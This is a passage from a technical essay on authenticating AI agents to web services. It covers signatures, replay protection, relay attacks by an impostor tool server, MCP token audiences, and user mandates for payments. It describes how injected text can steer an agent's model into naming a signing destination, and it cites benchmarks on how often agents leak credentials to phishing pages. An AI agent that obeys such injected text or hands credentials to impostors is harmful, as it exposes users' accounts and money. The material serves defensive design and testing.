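This is easy to get wrong, because a signature's bytes don't identify the message they belong to. In an attack the IETF describes, Alice sends Bob a signed request and Mallory intercepts it. Mallory writes a different request and constructs a new key under which the same signature bytes are valid for it. Bob accepts the request as Mallory's and signs a reply, but his signature covers only the request's signature and nothing else from the request. Mallory forwards the reply to Alice, who now has apparent proof that Bob answered her request.

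The second signer can fix this by signing the contents of the original message as well as its signature. Web Bot Auth requires this. If an outer signature covers an inner one, it must also cover every part of the request that the inner one covers. A browser that has changed one of those parts can't cover the agent's signature and has to sign only for itself. Even when both signatures are valid, they show only that the browser forwarded the agent's request, not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

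### Proof tokens for workloads

WIMSE, the IETF working group that adopted AIMS, has its own format for proofs between workloads. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, assume that each workload already has an identity token, which links its identifier to a public key. For Ana's agent, the identifier might be the one ending in agent-417. With each request, the agent sends the identity token and a freshly signed proof token, whose fields are:

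- the address of the request without its query string, or another name that the two sides have agreed
- an expiry time, seconds or minutes away
- a unique identifier, for example 128 random bits
- a hash of the identity token
- a hash of every other token in the request that says who the user is or what the agent may do

This list omits the HTTP method, so if the railway used the same address to show a booking and to cancel it, an attacker could use a proof made for showing the booking to cancel it. The query string, the body and ordinary headers are also unsigned. Campbell and Schwenkschuster accept that the proof does not protect against a gateway that actively tampers with requests.

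The server must not use another token to decide what the agent may do unless that token's hash is in the proof. This rule is stricter than anything in Web Bot Auth. The proof also takes the place of a bearer token in the Authorization header, and a request can have only one such header. Campbell and Schwenkschuster intended the proof to replace the bearer token, because a server that also accepted bearer tokens would be only as secure as those tokens. But MCP clients send Ana's access token in the same header, so they would have to move it to a different header to use WIMSE proofs.

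The table compares the four designs with a passkey login. For Web Bot Auth, it shows the minimum that covers only the host.

| Design | What shows freshness | Destination named | Tied to the connection | Content covered | Who is identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAuthn | Server's challenge | Origin and RP ID | No | The login only | Account owner's key |
| DPoP | Timestamp and identifier, optional server nonce | Address without query string | No | Method and access token | Holder of the token's key |
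| Certificate-bound token | New TLS handshake | Server's name, which the client checks when connecting | Yes | Everything, through encryption | Holder of the certificate's key |
| Web Bot Auth | Creation and expiry times | Host | No | Key directory's address | Whoever controls the directory |
| WIMSE proof token | Expiry time and identifier | Address without query string, or an agreed name | Optional | Identity token and user's tokens | Workload |

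### A captured request

What an agent leaves unsigned matters once an attacker has a copy of a request. Suppose the railway also offers an ordinary web interface, with a different address for each action. It requires a signature from AgentCo as well as Ana's access token. At 10:00:00 her runtime sends this request, with long values shortened:

```
POST /bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: rail.example
Authorization: Bearer 7hQ2...
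Signature-Agent: agent="https://agentco.example"
Signature-Input: agent=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="agent");
                 created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;
                 keyid="Vd0x...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: agent=:mB4t...:

{"train":"10:45","seats":1}
```

The signature lasts 60 seconds and covers the host but not the booking. A gateway copies whole requests into a log, and an attacker who can read the log finds this request at 10:00:12. The attacker can't sign anything new but has 48 seconds to reuse the signature. Each row below adds one part to what the signature covers.

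| Signature covers | What the attacker can still send |
|---|---|
| Host | Any request to rail.example, such as `DELETE /bookings/88` to cancel an earlier trip |
| + method | Any POST, such as one to `/refunds` with the attacker's bank details |
| + path | Any booking, such as eight seats on a later train |
| + hash of the body | The same booking again. At one request a second, that is 48 more tickets |
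| + nonce that the server remembers | Nothing, because the server has already seen the nonce |

Even the last row doesn't cover the query string, which isn't part of the path, or the Authorization header. An attacker who intercepted a request to read `/tickets?booking=88` could change the number to 89. The same attacker could replace Ana's token with one stolen from another customer and book the train on that customer's account. DPoP and WIMSE prevent this token swap by requiring a hash of the token. With HTTP Message Signatures, the runtime has to add the Authorization header to the list of components it signs.

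An attacker who controls the gateway can also delay a request. Suppose the gateway holds Ana's booking for 50 seconds. The runtime times out and retries, and the gateway then releases both requests. Fett and colleagues recommend a new proof for every retry, so the two requests have different nonces. Neither is a replay, so the server accepts both and Ana gets two tickets. To prevent this, the runtime could put a booking reference in the signed body and reuse it when it retries. The railway would then sell only one ticket per reference.

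### How much a server has to remember

To refuse repeats, a server must store each nonce until the signature that contains it expires. If it receives 1,000 requests a second and signatures last 60 seconds, that is

```
1,000 × 60 = 60,000 nonces
60,000 × 16 bytes = 960,000 bytes, or just under 1 MB
```

If the server also accepts signatures dated up to a minute ahead, in case the client's clock is fast, it has to keep each nonce for up to two minutes, and the total doubles. With the 24-hour lifetime that Web Bot Auth permits, the server would store 86.4 million nonces, or about 1.4 GB. The 64-byte nonces from the August draft would take up 5.5 GB. A real database would use more, because it also has to record when each entry expires.

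The list of used nonces therefore takes little storage when signatures are short-lived, but sharing it between servers is harder. If ten servers answer for rail.example and each keeps its own list, an attacker can send a captured request once to each of the nine that haven't seen it. Campbell and Schwenkschuster warn that replay protection fails if the attacker can influence which server receives the message. A shared list solves this, but every request then has to wait while one system checks the nonce and records it in a single step. If those were separate steps, two copies that arrived together could both pass.

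Meunier and Major leave the decision to each website, but say that a server whose list is unavailable shouldn't treat a valid signature as evidence that the request is new. A railway might reasonably compromise by checking nonces only for purchases and changes, and accepting the small risk of repeated searches.

### Timestamps and challenges

Nobody can sign a passkey challenge before the server issues it. A timestamp offers no such assurance, because the signer chooses it.

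Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who uses a work computer to sign a batch of proofs with future dates, then copies them to another machine. The employee can use them there later, without the key and outside the bank's controls. Malware could do the same with an agent's key. In ten minutes on AgentCo's machine, it could get the security chip to sign thousands of requests dated over the coming week, and removing the malware wouldn't cancel them.

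DPoP limits the damage because each proof contains a hash of the access token. If Ana's token lasts an hour, the prepared proofs work for at most an hour, and the attacker can't make proofs for a token that doesn't exist yet. Fett and colleagues therefore advise against long-lived tokens unless the server also issues nonces. A minimal Web Bot Auth signature contains no token hash, so the prepared signatures would keep working until AgentCo withdrew the key and websites refreshed their copies of the directory.

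A server nonce solves the problem directly, since the attacker can't predict it. The obvious way to use one is to ask for a new challenge before every call. If each challenge costs an extra round trip of 50 milliseconds and Ana's agent makes its 40 calls one after another, the delay is

```
40 × 50 ms = 2,000 ms = 2 seconds
```

DPoP avoids most of this delay. When a call arrives without a nonce, the server rejects it and supplies one, and the runtime tries again. After that, the server can include the next nonce in its normal replies, so only the first call needs the extra round trip and the total delay is 50 milliseconds. The runtime may also use one nonce for several calls. The nonce shows that the proof is recent, and the server can still detect a repeat from the unique identifier in each proof. The server can also write its own time into the nonce, so it doesn't matter if the client's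 clock is wrong.

The two newer drafts provide less support for server challenges. A website that uses Web Bot Auth can refuse a request and ask for a signature with a nonce. WIMSE has no standard field in which a server could send a challenge, so the two sides would have to agree on one themselves.

A service could also check one signature and then issue a session credential for the remaining calls. Meunier and Major mention this as a way to save processing time, but it brings back the risk of a stolen token. They suggest that the session expire no later than the signature and allow nothing the signature didn't cover. For an agent that makes 40 calls, signing each one is probably better.

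### Tests for an implementer

Most of these weaknesses come from optional fields or from checks a server skips, so a developer can find them by attacking a test account. The test requests should go through the public address and every gateway, since a gateway may remove or rewrite what the server needs to check.

1. Resend a valid request, unchanged, before it expires. Then send it to each of the other servers behind the same address. For anything that spends money or changes data, every copy should fail.
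2. Alter one part at a time and keep the old signature. Try the method, path, query string, access token and body. When changing the body, leave the Content-Digest header as it was, to find out whether the server really hashes the body.
3. Delay a request until just after it expires. Then sign one with tomorrow's date. If the server issues nonces, leave the nonce out. The server should reject all three.
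4. Use the token without its key. Send it as a plain bearer token, then with a valid proof from a newly generated key. For Web Bot Auth, publish a key on a test domain, make one honest request, and then sign another with the same key while naming a different company's directory.

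## Binding the signature to the right service

An agent can sign every part of a request and still help an impostor if the signature is valid at a service other than the one the agent is connected to. Passkeys prevent this because the browser supplies the site's name. An agent's runtime could likewise supply the service's name, provided its designers don't leave that to the model.

### One relay, four answers

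Suppose Ana's agent looks for a tool that sells train tickets and finds rail-tools.example, which an impostor runs. When the agent asks for a ticket, the impostor opens its own connection to rail.example, claims to be Ana's agent and receives a challenge, c. The impostor forwards c to Ana's agent and asks it to authenticate to rail.example. The agent's connection shows no errors, because the impostor owns rail-tools.example and has a valid certificate for it.

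The railway already has a public key on file for Ana's agent, and k is the matching private key. The outcome depends on what the runtime sends back.

| The runtime sends | What happens at rail.example |
|---|---|
| Ana's bearer token for the railway | The impostor can do anything the token permits until it expires |
| `Sign(k, c)` | The railway accepts it, and the impostor is logged in |
| `Sign(k, (c, "rail.example"))`, with the name copied by the model from the impostor's message | The railway accepts it, and the impostor is logged in |
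| `Sign(k, (c, "rail-tools.example"))`, with the name read by the runtime from its own TLS connection | The railway rejects it, because the name is wrong |

An impostor service that receives an agent's bearer token can use it without a challenge from the real service. If the agent instead signs a challenge, but the signature doesn't name the intended service, the impostor gets only one login, although that session may last long enough for many purchases.

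Including the destination in the signed data doesn't help if the model supplies it. The model reads "rail.example" in the impostor's message and passes it to the runtime, which signs it along with the railway's challenge. The railway then receives a valid signature over its own name and challenge, and it can't tell that the name came from the impostor.

The relay fails only when the runtime ignores any name given in the message and signs the name it verified when it connected. If the impostor changes the signed name to rail.example, the signature no longer matches. The runtime must refuse connections with invalid certificates, and the railway must check that the signed name is its own.

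If a developer gives the model a tool such as `sign(challenge, destination)`, injected text could determine both arguments. It is safer to have the model propose a request and the runtime open the connection and fill in the destination.

### Whether a model would notice

Three sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that a careful model would often spot the impostor without any of this, but not reliably enough to protect an account.

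*CredLeakBench* (2026) measured how often agents leak credentials on pages with different signs of phishing. Opus 4.8, no longer Anthropic's newest model, leaked them in 51.6% of cases with an unencrypted connection and 4.7% of cases with a certificate warning. Nearly every model leaked most often over unencrypted connections. Two much smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also leaked often when there was a certificate warning, a wrong domain or a wrong service identity.

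The runtime could prevent the first two kinds of leak with a fixed rule that refuses unencrypted connections and invalid certificates. A page at rail-tools.example would pass both checks, because only its name is wrong.

*ScamWorld* (2026) tested web agents against many kinds of online fraud. Pages that impersonated a service to collect logins, card details or one-time codes succeeded between 4% and 10% of the time across six sets of results. The figures are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 trials each, too few to rank the agents. Even a low rate adds up, though. If an agent had a 5% chance of being fooled by each page, independently, then 20 such pages would fool it at least once with a probability of

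```
1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64
```

A comparison of two names gives the same answer every time.

*ScamWorld* also tested consent screens that request more access than the task needs. These attacks succeeded between 0% and 60% of the time, but each figure appears to come from about five trials. Binding a signature to a service's name wouldn't prevent them, because the consent screen can belong to the genuine service.

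The attack in *LoginTrap* (2026) starts by persuading an agent that it has to log in somewhere to finish a harmless task. If the agent's only credentials are keys stored by service name, it will have none for the attacker's page. The attack may well work if the model has a password it can type.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, is the most direct attempt to give agents the protection that passkeys give people. It separates these roles:

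- The agent is the model together with every process it starts. The design treats all of this as untrusted.
- The runtime launches the agent and owns its network connections.
- The authenticator is a background program with its own system privileges. It keeps keys in secure hardware, decides whether to sign, and signs.
- The relying party is the service, such as rail.example.
- The human approver is Ana, who has an ordinary passkey.

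A company can also place its identity provider, the system that manages its employees' logins, in front of the services to apply company policy.

The authenticator creates a separate credential key for each pairing of an agent with a service. If Ana has three agents and each uses five services, the authenticator holds 15 credential keys. On a laptop, a credential key lasts until someone revokes it or Ana's mandate (her signed statement of what the agent may do) expires. In the cloud, it lasts for one task. The authenticator also has a key that identifies the device and another for signing a log of the agent's actions.

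To register with the railway, the runtime requests a nonce. The authenticator creates a key pair for rail.example and produces an attestation that includes the nonce. It shows Ana a draft mandate in plain language, on her computer or phone, and she signs it with her passkey. The railway checks the attestation and the signed mandate, then links the new public key to her account as a credential it can revoke separately.

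When the agent later authenticates, the authenticator signs a structure called AgentData. It contains most of what a passkey signs, plus some fields that only an agent needs.

| AgentData field | Closest equivalent in a passkey login |
|---|---|
| RP ID and origin, which the runtime takes from the live TLS connection | RP ID and origin from the browser |
| The service's challenge | The same |
| Credential ID | Credential ID, which a passkey login sends unsigned |
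| Counter | Counter, but here it must always rise |
| Flag `mb`: the agent is acting within its mandate | Flag for user presence |
| Flag `ha`: a human approved this particular action | Flag for user verification |
| Assurance level, from 0 to 3 | Attestation, which a passkey gives only at registration |
| Hash of the mandate | None |
| The action | None |

If the `ha` flag is set, the message also includes a signature from Ana's passkey over a hash of the AgentData, so nobody can reuse her approval for another action.

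The railway then makes these checks, in this order:

1. It has the credential on file and hasn't revoked it.
2. The RP ID and origin are its own.
3. The challenge is fresh and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter has gone up.
6. The mandate's hash matches the one Ana registered, and the mandate hasn't expired.
7. The mandate permits the action.
8. The assurance level satisfies both the mandate and the railway's own policy.
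9. If the action needs human approval, a valid approval is attached.

If everything passes, the railway issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key, using DPoP.

In the relay above, the runtime would report rail-tools.example, and the authenticator would find no key for it. If a faulty authenticator signed anyway, the railway would see the wrong origin. The same two checks stop a relay against a passkey. The mandate adds a third, because the authenticator won't sign for a service that Ana hasn't approved.

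The authenticator relies on the runtime for the service's name, just as a passkey device relies on the browser. Ganesan claims this protection against injected text and hostile servers, but not against malware on the same machine. Malware that altered the runtime could presumably make it report rail.example while connected to a different service.

It may also be hard to ensure that the runtime owns every connection. A coding agent often runs other programs, such as the version-control tool Git, that open their own connections. The design supplies credentials to Git through Git's plug-in system, so the trusted name would probably have to come from Git. Services that support none of the design's methods still get an old-style token. The authenticator keeps that token away from the model, but anyone who steals the token can use it.

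An agent could also get approval for one action and then carry out another. The signed AgentData specifies the action, but the agent then uses an access token, and a standard DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body. A tool server that receives every call at one address would still have to check that each call matches what the authenticator signed.

Nobody has tested how much these problems matter. Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation and reports no measurements of speed or usability. The security analysis is an informal argument, though Ganesan plans a formal model in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols. The design looks sound to me against the relay, since it copies a mechanism that has been used for years. But the protocol that Lowe broke also looked sound for 17 years, and the Agent Authenticator has many more parts.

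### A signed demand from the service

In a passkey login, the service's challenge is an unsigned random number, so an impostor can forward it as its own. In *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), the service signs its demand for authorization. The latest version, draft 11 (25 September), is a personal proposal that no IETF working group has adopted.

In AAuth, an agent has one signing key, and its provider (AgentCo, for Ana's agent) vouches for that key. Ana chooses a person server, which represents her, asks for her consent and issues tokens. In the arrangement where the railway relies on Ana's person server, a booking works as follows:

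1. The agent asks the person server for a person token. This identifies Ana to rail.example and to no other service.
2. The agent sends the railway a signed request with the person token.
3. If the railway needs consent for the booking, it refuses and returns a resource token, which describes the access it requires.
4. The agent checks the resource token and takes it to the person server.
5. The person server asks Ana if necessary, then issues an authorization token for the agent's key.
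6. The agent repeats the request with the new token.

With some fields left out, the railway's resource token might contain:

```
{"iss":"https://rail.example",      the service making the demand
 "aud":"https://person.example",    the server that may act on it
 "agent_jkt":"p7Xc...",             a hash of the calling agent's key
 "scope":"bookings.create",         the access required
 "exp":1796465100}                  when it expires
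```

The railway signs these fields, and the token should expire within five minutes. Before acting on the token, the agent must check that the issuer is the service it sent the request to and that the hash is of the agent's own key.

If the impostor at rail-tools.example forwards a genuine resource token from the railway, both checks fail. The issuer is rail.example, which isn't where the agent sent its request, and the hash is of the key the impostor used to call the railway. The impostor can instead sign a demand in its own name, but any resulting token will name rail-tools.example as its audience. This closely resembles Lowe's repair. The runtime should make the comparisons, using its own record of the connection.

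AAuth also requires a signature on every request, using HTTP Message Signatures. The signature covers the method, host, path and the header that carries the agent's token, so a signature made for rail-tools.example fails at rail.example. By default, it covers the body only in requests to person servers and similar authorities, because services handle uploads and other traffic that is awkward to hash. A service can require more coverage.

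AAuth has no nonces, and by default a server accepts a signature for 60 seconds. A server may reject repeats by remembering the key, time, method, host and path of each request. This check could reject genuine calls in MCP, where every tool call is normally a POST to the same address. Signatures record the time in whole seconds, so two calls signed with the same key in the same second would look like a repeat.

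Mutual TLS was one of two existing methods Hardt could choose from. It authenticates a whole connection, but a service may want different proof for different paths. Mutual TLS also requires a system for issuing certificates, and it fails when a proxy terminates the TLS connection. The certificate objection seems weaker than the other two, since OAuth's certificate-bound tokens let a client issue its own certificate.

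DPoP suits services that already use OAuth, because it needs an existing access token. An AAuth agent may not have one. It is supposed to identify itself on its first call to a service that has no record of it, and to give stronger proof later if the service requires it. These differences affect convenience and first contact, but DPoP would also stop the relay because it already signs the request's address.

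Unlike the Agent Authenticator, AAuth uses the same key at every service. Hardt acknowledges that services could compare keys and link Ana's activity, even though each sees a different identifier for her. Using one key also removes one of the obstacles to a relay. With a separate key for each service, a signature for the wrong service fails even if the server doesn't check the name, but with one key, the server can reject it only by checking the name.

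### Tokens that name their audience

The two designs above are proposals, whereas MCP is in wide use and relies mostly on bearer tokens. MCP binds a token to a service by naming an audience, the one service that should accept the token. The current rules are in the revision dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets a target date of 30 March 2027 for the next revision.

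The audience comes from a parameter called `resource`, which an OAuth extension, RFC 8707, defines. The runtime must include it both when it sends Ana to the authorization server and when it collects the token. For the railway's real tool server, the parameter would be:

```
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Ftools.rail.example
```

The encoded text is the server's web address, which can include a port and a path. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should make this address as specific as they can. This matters when one company runs several tool servers on one host, because a token that names only the host might work at all of them.

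Suppose the impostor at rail-tools.example tells the runtime to get its token from the railway's real authorization server. This is a normal step, since a tool server is allowed to name its authorization server. Ana's browser opens the real login page, her passkey works, and she approves access. The passkey doesn't protect her because she is at the railway's own site.

The `resource` parameter stops the attack. The runtime requests a token for https://rail-tools.example, the server it intends to call. The authorization server can refuse because it has no such service, or it can issue a token with that URL as the audience. In the second case, the impostor receives the token, but the railway's real tool server must reject it.

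The runtime has to take the value from the address it is calling. If it copied the value from text the impostor supplied, the impostor could name tools.rail.example and get a token that works there. That would be the same mistake as letting the model supply the destination for a signature.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the binding works only when the authorization server supports the parameter. Clients must send the parameter either way, a rule that dates back at least to the revision of 18 June 2025 (Model Context Protocol (2025)). If the authorization server ignores the parameter, the tool server must verify in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token.

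In a related attack, someone who runs one authorization server tries to confuse the client about which server it is dealing with, so that it sends them a login code from an honest server. To prevent this, the client must record the chosen server's name before opening Ana's browser and compare it character by character with the name in the reply. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, lists this check among the changes in the July revision. However, authorization servers are only encouraged to include their name. If a server omits its name and hasn't announced that it includes one, the client proceeds without the check. A later revision of MCP is expected to make the name mandatory.

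A stolen bearer token still works at the service named as its audience, so a service that needs more protection also has to require DPoP or a client certificate.

### Honest programs in the middle

A browser usually connects either to the site itself or to a proxy that holds the site's certificate. An agent often connects to a tool server, which then contacts the railway. To the railway, an honest tool server looks much like the impostor because both take a request from Ana's agent and send another to rail.example, and binding the signature to a name doesn't distinguish them.

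| Program between the agent and the railway | Name the runtime reads | If the program forwards the agent's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway with the railway's own certificate | rail.example | The railway accepts it |
| AgentCo's proxy, which decrypts outgoing traffic with certificates the runtime trusts | rail.example | The railway accepts it, even if an attacker controls the proxy |
| Honest tool server at travel-tools.example | travel-tools.example | The railway rejects it |
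| Impostor at rail-tools.example | rail-tools.example | The railway rejects it |

The railway is right to reject the honest tool server's copy, because it cannot safely make an exception for that server. The tool server therefore needs its own credential for the railway.

MCP makes this a rule by banning token passthrough, in which a tool server accepts a token that was not issued for it and forwards it to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that passthrough can bypass limits that a service applies to particular clients, and that it leaves misleading logs, because the railway's records may not show that the tool server sent the request. Also, if several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one service can use the token at the others. A tool server that calls the railway must therefore act as an OAuth client and get a separate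 token from the railway's authorization server.

Under this rule, each credential covers one hop. The runtime proves its identity to the tool server, and the tool server proves its own to the railway, so the railway can no longer check directly that Ana's agent made the original request.

AAuth is designed to keep that link. When the tool server asks Ana's person server for access to the railway, it signs the request with its own key and attaches the token it received from her agent as evidence of whom it is acting for. The person server compares the token's audience with the identity of the server that signed the request. For this check to work, the tool server must publish the matching public key on its own domain. If another company's server tried to use a stolen token, its identity wouldn't match the token's audience and the request would fail.

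An honest program in the middle can also become a target because so many users share it. The MCP guidance describes an attack on a tool server that uses a single client ID for everyone at another company's authorization server. Applied to the railway, it would go like this:

1. Ana connects to the railway through the tool server and approves access. The railway's authorization server stores a cookie in her browser, recording that she has approved this client ID.
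2. An attacker registers a program of their own with the tool server and gives a return address that they control.
3. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts a new authorization for that program.
4. She clicks it. The railway's authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The tool server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for an access token and can use the tool server to reach the railway as Ana.

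This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its legitimate authority for the attacker. Checking the names of the tool server and the railway doesn't help, because both are correct. The tool server must get Ana's consent separately for each program that wants to use it, and send codes only to the exact address that program registered. The attack depends on programs being able to register themselves. MCP's July revision discourages self-registration, but tool servers that still allow it remain exposed.

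### Meeting a service for the first time

A missing passkey exposes a fake railway only because Ana registered at the real one earlier. An agent that finds services as it works will often have no key for honest services either, so it can't use a missing key to identify impostors.

If the runtime creates a key for each new service, the impostor at rail-tools.example gets one too. That key is useless at rail.example, so the relay still fails. But the impostor may not need a relay, because it could take Ana's card details and never send a ticket. A correct name shows that the agent is dealing with the same service as before, but a first visit has no earlier visit to compare with.

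Under Ganesan's proposal, Ana must approve each new service, because the authenticator won't sign for one that her mandate doesn't permit. This is safer than registering services automatically, but it relies on Ana to notice that rail-tools.example isn't the railway. NIST's definition of phishing resistance was meant to avoid this sort of reliance. However, she would have to judge each service's name only once, and could do so on a screen that the service doesn't control.

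AAuth requires no registration before the first call. Before the person server identifies Ana to a new service, it should ask her and show her the service's name and description, both of which the service writes itself. The service can't falsely claim to be at rail.example, because software must check that the description came from the address it names, but it can call itself "Rail Tickets". It would therefore help if the person server displayed the domain prominently.

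Hardt also considers a web page that links to an AAuth service. An attacker's page could use such a link to steer the agent to a service Ana never had in mind. The draft advises agents to record where they found each link, so that a service Ana named can be told apart from one found on a stranger's page.

An unknown tool server can also do harm before anyone logs in. In MCP, the runtime finds the authorization server by fetching addresses that the tool server supplies. A malicious tool server can supply an address inside AgentCo's own network, such as 169.254.169.254, where several cloud platforms give programs their credentials. The MCP guidance recommends that clients refuse private addresses and check again after every redirect. An attacker can still make a domain name point to a harmless address during the check and an internal one afterwards, so the guidance suggests sending these requests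 through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

AgentCo could also make some first meetings safer by recording which service Ana names. If she tells her agent to book at rail.example, the runtime can store that name before the model reads any outside text. It can then get her approval before using her identity or card anywhere else. If she asks only for a cheap ticket to Leeds, the runtime has no name to store. AgentCo could keep a list of approved ticket sellers, but Ana would then depend on AgentCo to choose them well, and her agent couldn't use a new seller until AgentCo added it.

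## Proving what the user delegated

When Ana logs in with a passkey, her touch on the sensor shows that she is present, and the railway treats what follows in that session as her doing. Her agent usually works while she is away, so when it tries to buy a ticket, the railway has to establish without her which agent is calling, whom it is acting for, and what that person allowed it to do.

Authenticating the agent proves only which agent is calling. The runtime can prove that it is agent-417 of AgentCo and that its request is new and intended for rail.example, but an agent with no customer could prove the same. Ana's login from last week doesn't show what she delegated either, because its signature doesn't cover the agent's identity, a price limit or an expiry time for the agent's authority.

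These facts therefore need a signed record. In most OAuth systems, an authorization server creates it after asking Ana. In some newer payment protocols, her own device can create it.

### An authorization server vouches

OAuth's general tool for this is token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693. A program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person, and optionally an actor token, which represents whoever is acting for that person. It can also state where it wants to use the result. If the server's policy allows the exchange, it issues a new token. For Ana's booking, this might contain:

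```
{"iss":"https://login.rail.example",
 "aud":"https://tools.rail.example",
 "sub":"ana",                                                 for whom
 "act":{"sub":"spiffe://agentco.example/booking/agent-417"},  who acts
 "scope":"bookings.create",                                   within what limits
 "exp":1796468400}
```

The tool server gets all three facts in one signed object, which DPoP or a client certificate can tie to the agent's key. But if the program leaves out the actor token, the authorization server may issue a token that names only Ana. The standard calls this impersonation, and it creates the same record-keeping problem as lending the agent her login.

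The scope `bookings.create` sets no price limit, but a companion standard, RFC 9396, lets a program describe the permission it wants in structured data instead. One of its examples requests a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. A server-issued token can therefore be as precise as Ana likes, but it contains nothing she signed. If she disputes the ticket, the railway can show only that an authorization server reported her consent.

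*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the three facts in separate tokens. An ordinary login token identifies the user, an agent token describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets the limits. Since people express their wishes in everyday language, the paper also suggests translating these into access rules that software can enforce and a person can inspect. The translation is a weak point, because if it turns "a cheap ticket" into the wrong rule, every later check will enforce it.

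Employers often want to decide for themselves which applications may connect to which services. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, is an OAuth extension for this purpose. Suppose Ana is booking a business trip and her employer runs an identity provider:

1. Ana logs in to the agent's application through the identity provider, perhaps with a passkey. The application receives a signed statement of who she is.
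2. The application sends this statement back to the identity provider in a token exchange and asks for access to the railway.
3. If company policy allows it, the identity provider returns an ID-JAG. This short-lived, signed grant names Ana, the application and the railway's authorization server.
4. The application authenticates to the railway's authorization server, presents the grant and receives an access token.

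Ana doesn't have to approve the connection on a separate consent screen. This saves employees many prompts and lets the employer cut off an application in one place. But the grant proves that her employer lets this application act for her, not that she asked for a ticket. The railway also has to trust the identity provider completely, since whoever controls it can produce a grant for any employee.

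Draft standards for agent identity don't necessarily cover the user. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), whose authors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, lets a platform vouch for an agent to a service the agent has never used before. It covers agents acting on their own behalf and leaves those acting for a user to other mechanisms.

### A mandate from the user

The alternative is a mandate, which the Agent Authenticator also relies on. Mandates are the basis of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and updated to version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate, a Checkout Mandate that shows the merchant what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate that shows the companies handling the payment how much the agent may pay, and to whom.

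Each kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before anyone knows the exact purchase, and a closed mandate approves one particular purchase. If Ana is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she will be away, she approves open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs closed ones that must stay within her limits.

The agent drafts the mandates, but Ana approves them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. If she won't be present for the purchase, the agent must first tell her how it has interpreted her request, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. A merchant that finds the request too vague can require her to come back and confirm it.

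It is natural to assume that Ana signs the mandate, but AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two models, and she signs in only one of them:

- **User credential.** An issuer such as Ana's bank has already put a digital credential on her phone. The phone shows her the limits and signs them once she approves. The railway trusts the issuer to ensure that the phone asks her properly, and doesn't need a relationship with AgentCo.
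- **Trusted agent provider.** AgentCo shows Ana the limits in its own app and signs the mandate with AgentCo's key. The railway has to trust AgentCo directly, and AgentCo must keep the agent from using that key on its own.

The example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* uses an agent provider's key. Such a mandate is more like a token from an authorization server than a passkey signature, because the railway still has only a company's statement that Ana agreed.

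Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), which Mastercard developed with Google, does require a signature from the user's device. It builds a chain of three layers, in which each of the first two contains the public key that verifies the next:

| Layer | Who signs | Content | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card provider | Details of Ana's card, and her phone's public key | About a year |
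| 2 | Ana's phone | Her limits, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | Agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final checkout, for the merchant | About five minutes |

If Ana is present, the second layer contains the purchase itself and lasts about 15 minutes, and there is no third layer.

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says the two designs are complementary. AP2 defines how the parties create and share a user's instructions, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove those instructions to one another.

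### One ticket, at most €200, until 18:00

Suppose that at 10:00 Ana tells her agent to buy one ticket for tomorrow from rail.example, for at most €200, by 18:00 today. In AP2's format, with long values shortened, her open Payment Mandate might be:

```
{"vct":"mandate.payment.open.1",
 "constraints":[
   {"type":"payment.amount_range","currency":"EUR","min":0,"max":20000},
   {"type":"payment.allowed_payees",
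    "allowed":[{"id":"rail","name":"Example Rail",
                "website":"https://rail.example"}]},
   {"type":"payment.reference","conditional_transaction_id":"FzLo..."}],
 "cnf":{"jwk":{ the agent's public key }},
 "iat":1796464800,"exp":1796493600}
```

AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so Ana's €200 limit is written as 20000. But AP2 illustrates the maximum elsewhere with 100.50, which could lead developers to use euros by mistake. A program that wrote 200 would limit Ana to €2, and one that read 20000 as euros would let the agent spend a hundred times too much.

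The matching open Checkout Mandate allows one item, lists the trains that would suit Ana and names rail.example as the only merchant. Her phone signs hashes of the contents of both mandates, each made with a random value so that nobody can guess the content from the hash. The agent can then show each company only the parts it needs to check. Unless the railway also processes its own payments, it may never learn that Ana would have paid €200. This is useful because a seller who knew her limit could raise the price to match it.

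At 15:00 the agent finds a suitable train for €189, and the purchase goes ahead:

1. The railway writes a checkout with the train, the quantity and the price, and signs it.
2. The runtime creates a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the railway's signed checkout, and the Payment Mandate gives the amount as 18900.
3. The runtime signs both with the agent's key. Each signature also covers a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
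4. The credential provider, which is the bank or wallet that releases Ana's payment details, checks the two Payment Mandates and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The railway checks the two Checkout Mandates. It verifies the signatures, compares the hash with that of its own checkout, and tests the purchase against each of Ana's limits.
6. The railway's payment processor checks that the payment credential is for this checkout and takes the money. Signed receipts go back to the agent.

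The following table shows what happens if one detail changes.

| Change | Who refuses | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket costs €219 | Credential provider | 21,900 is more than 20,000 |
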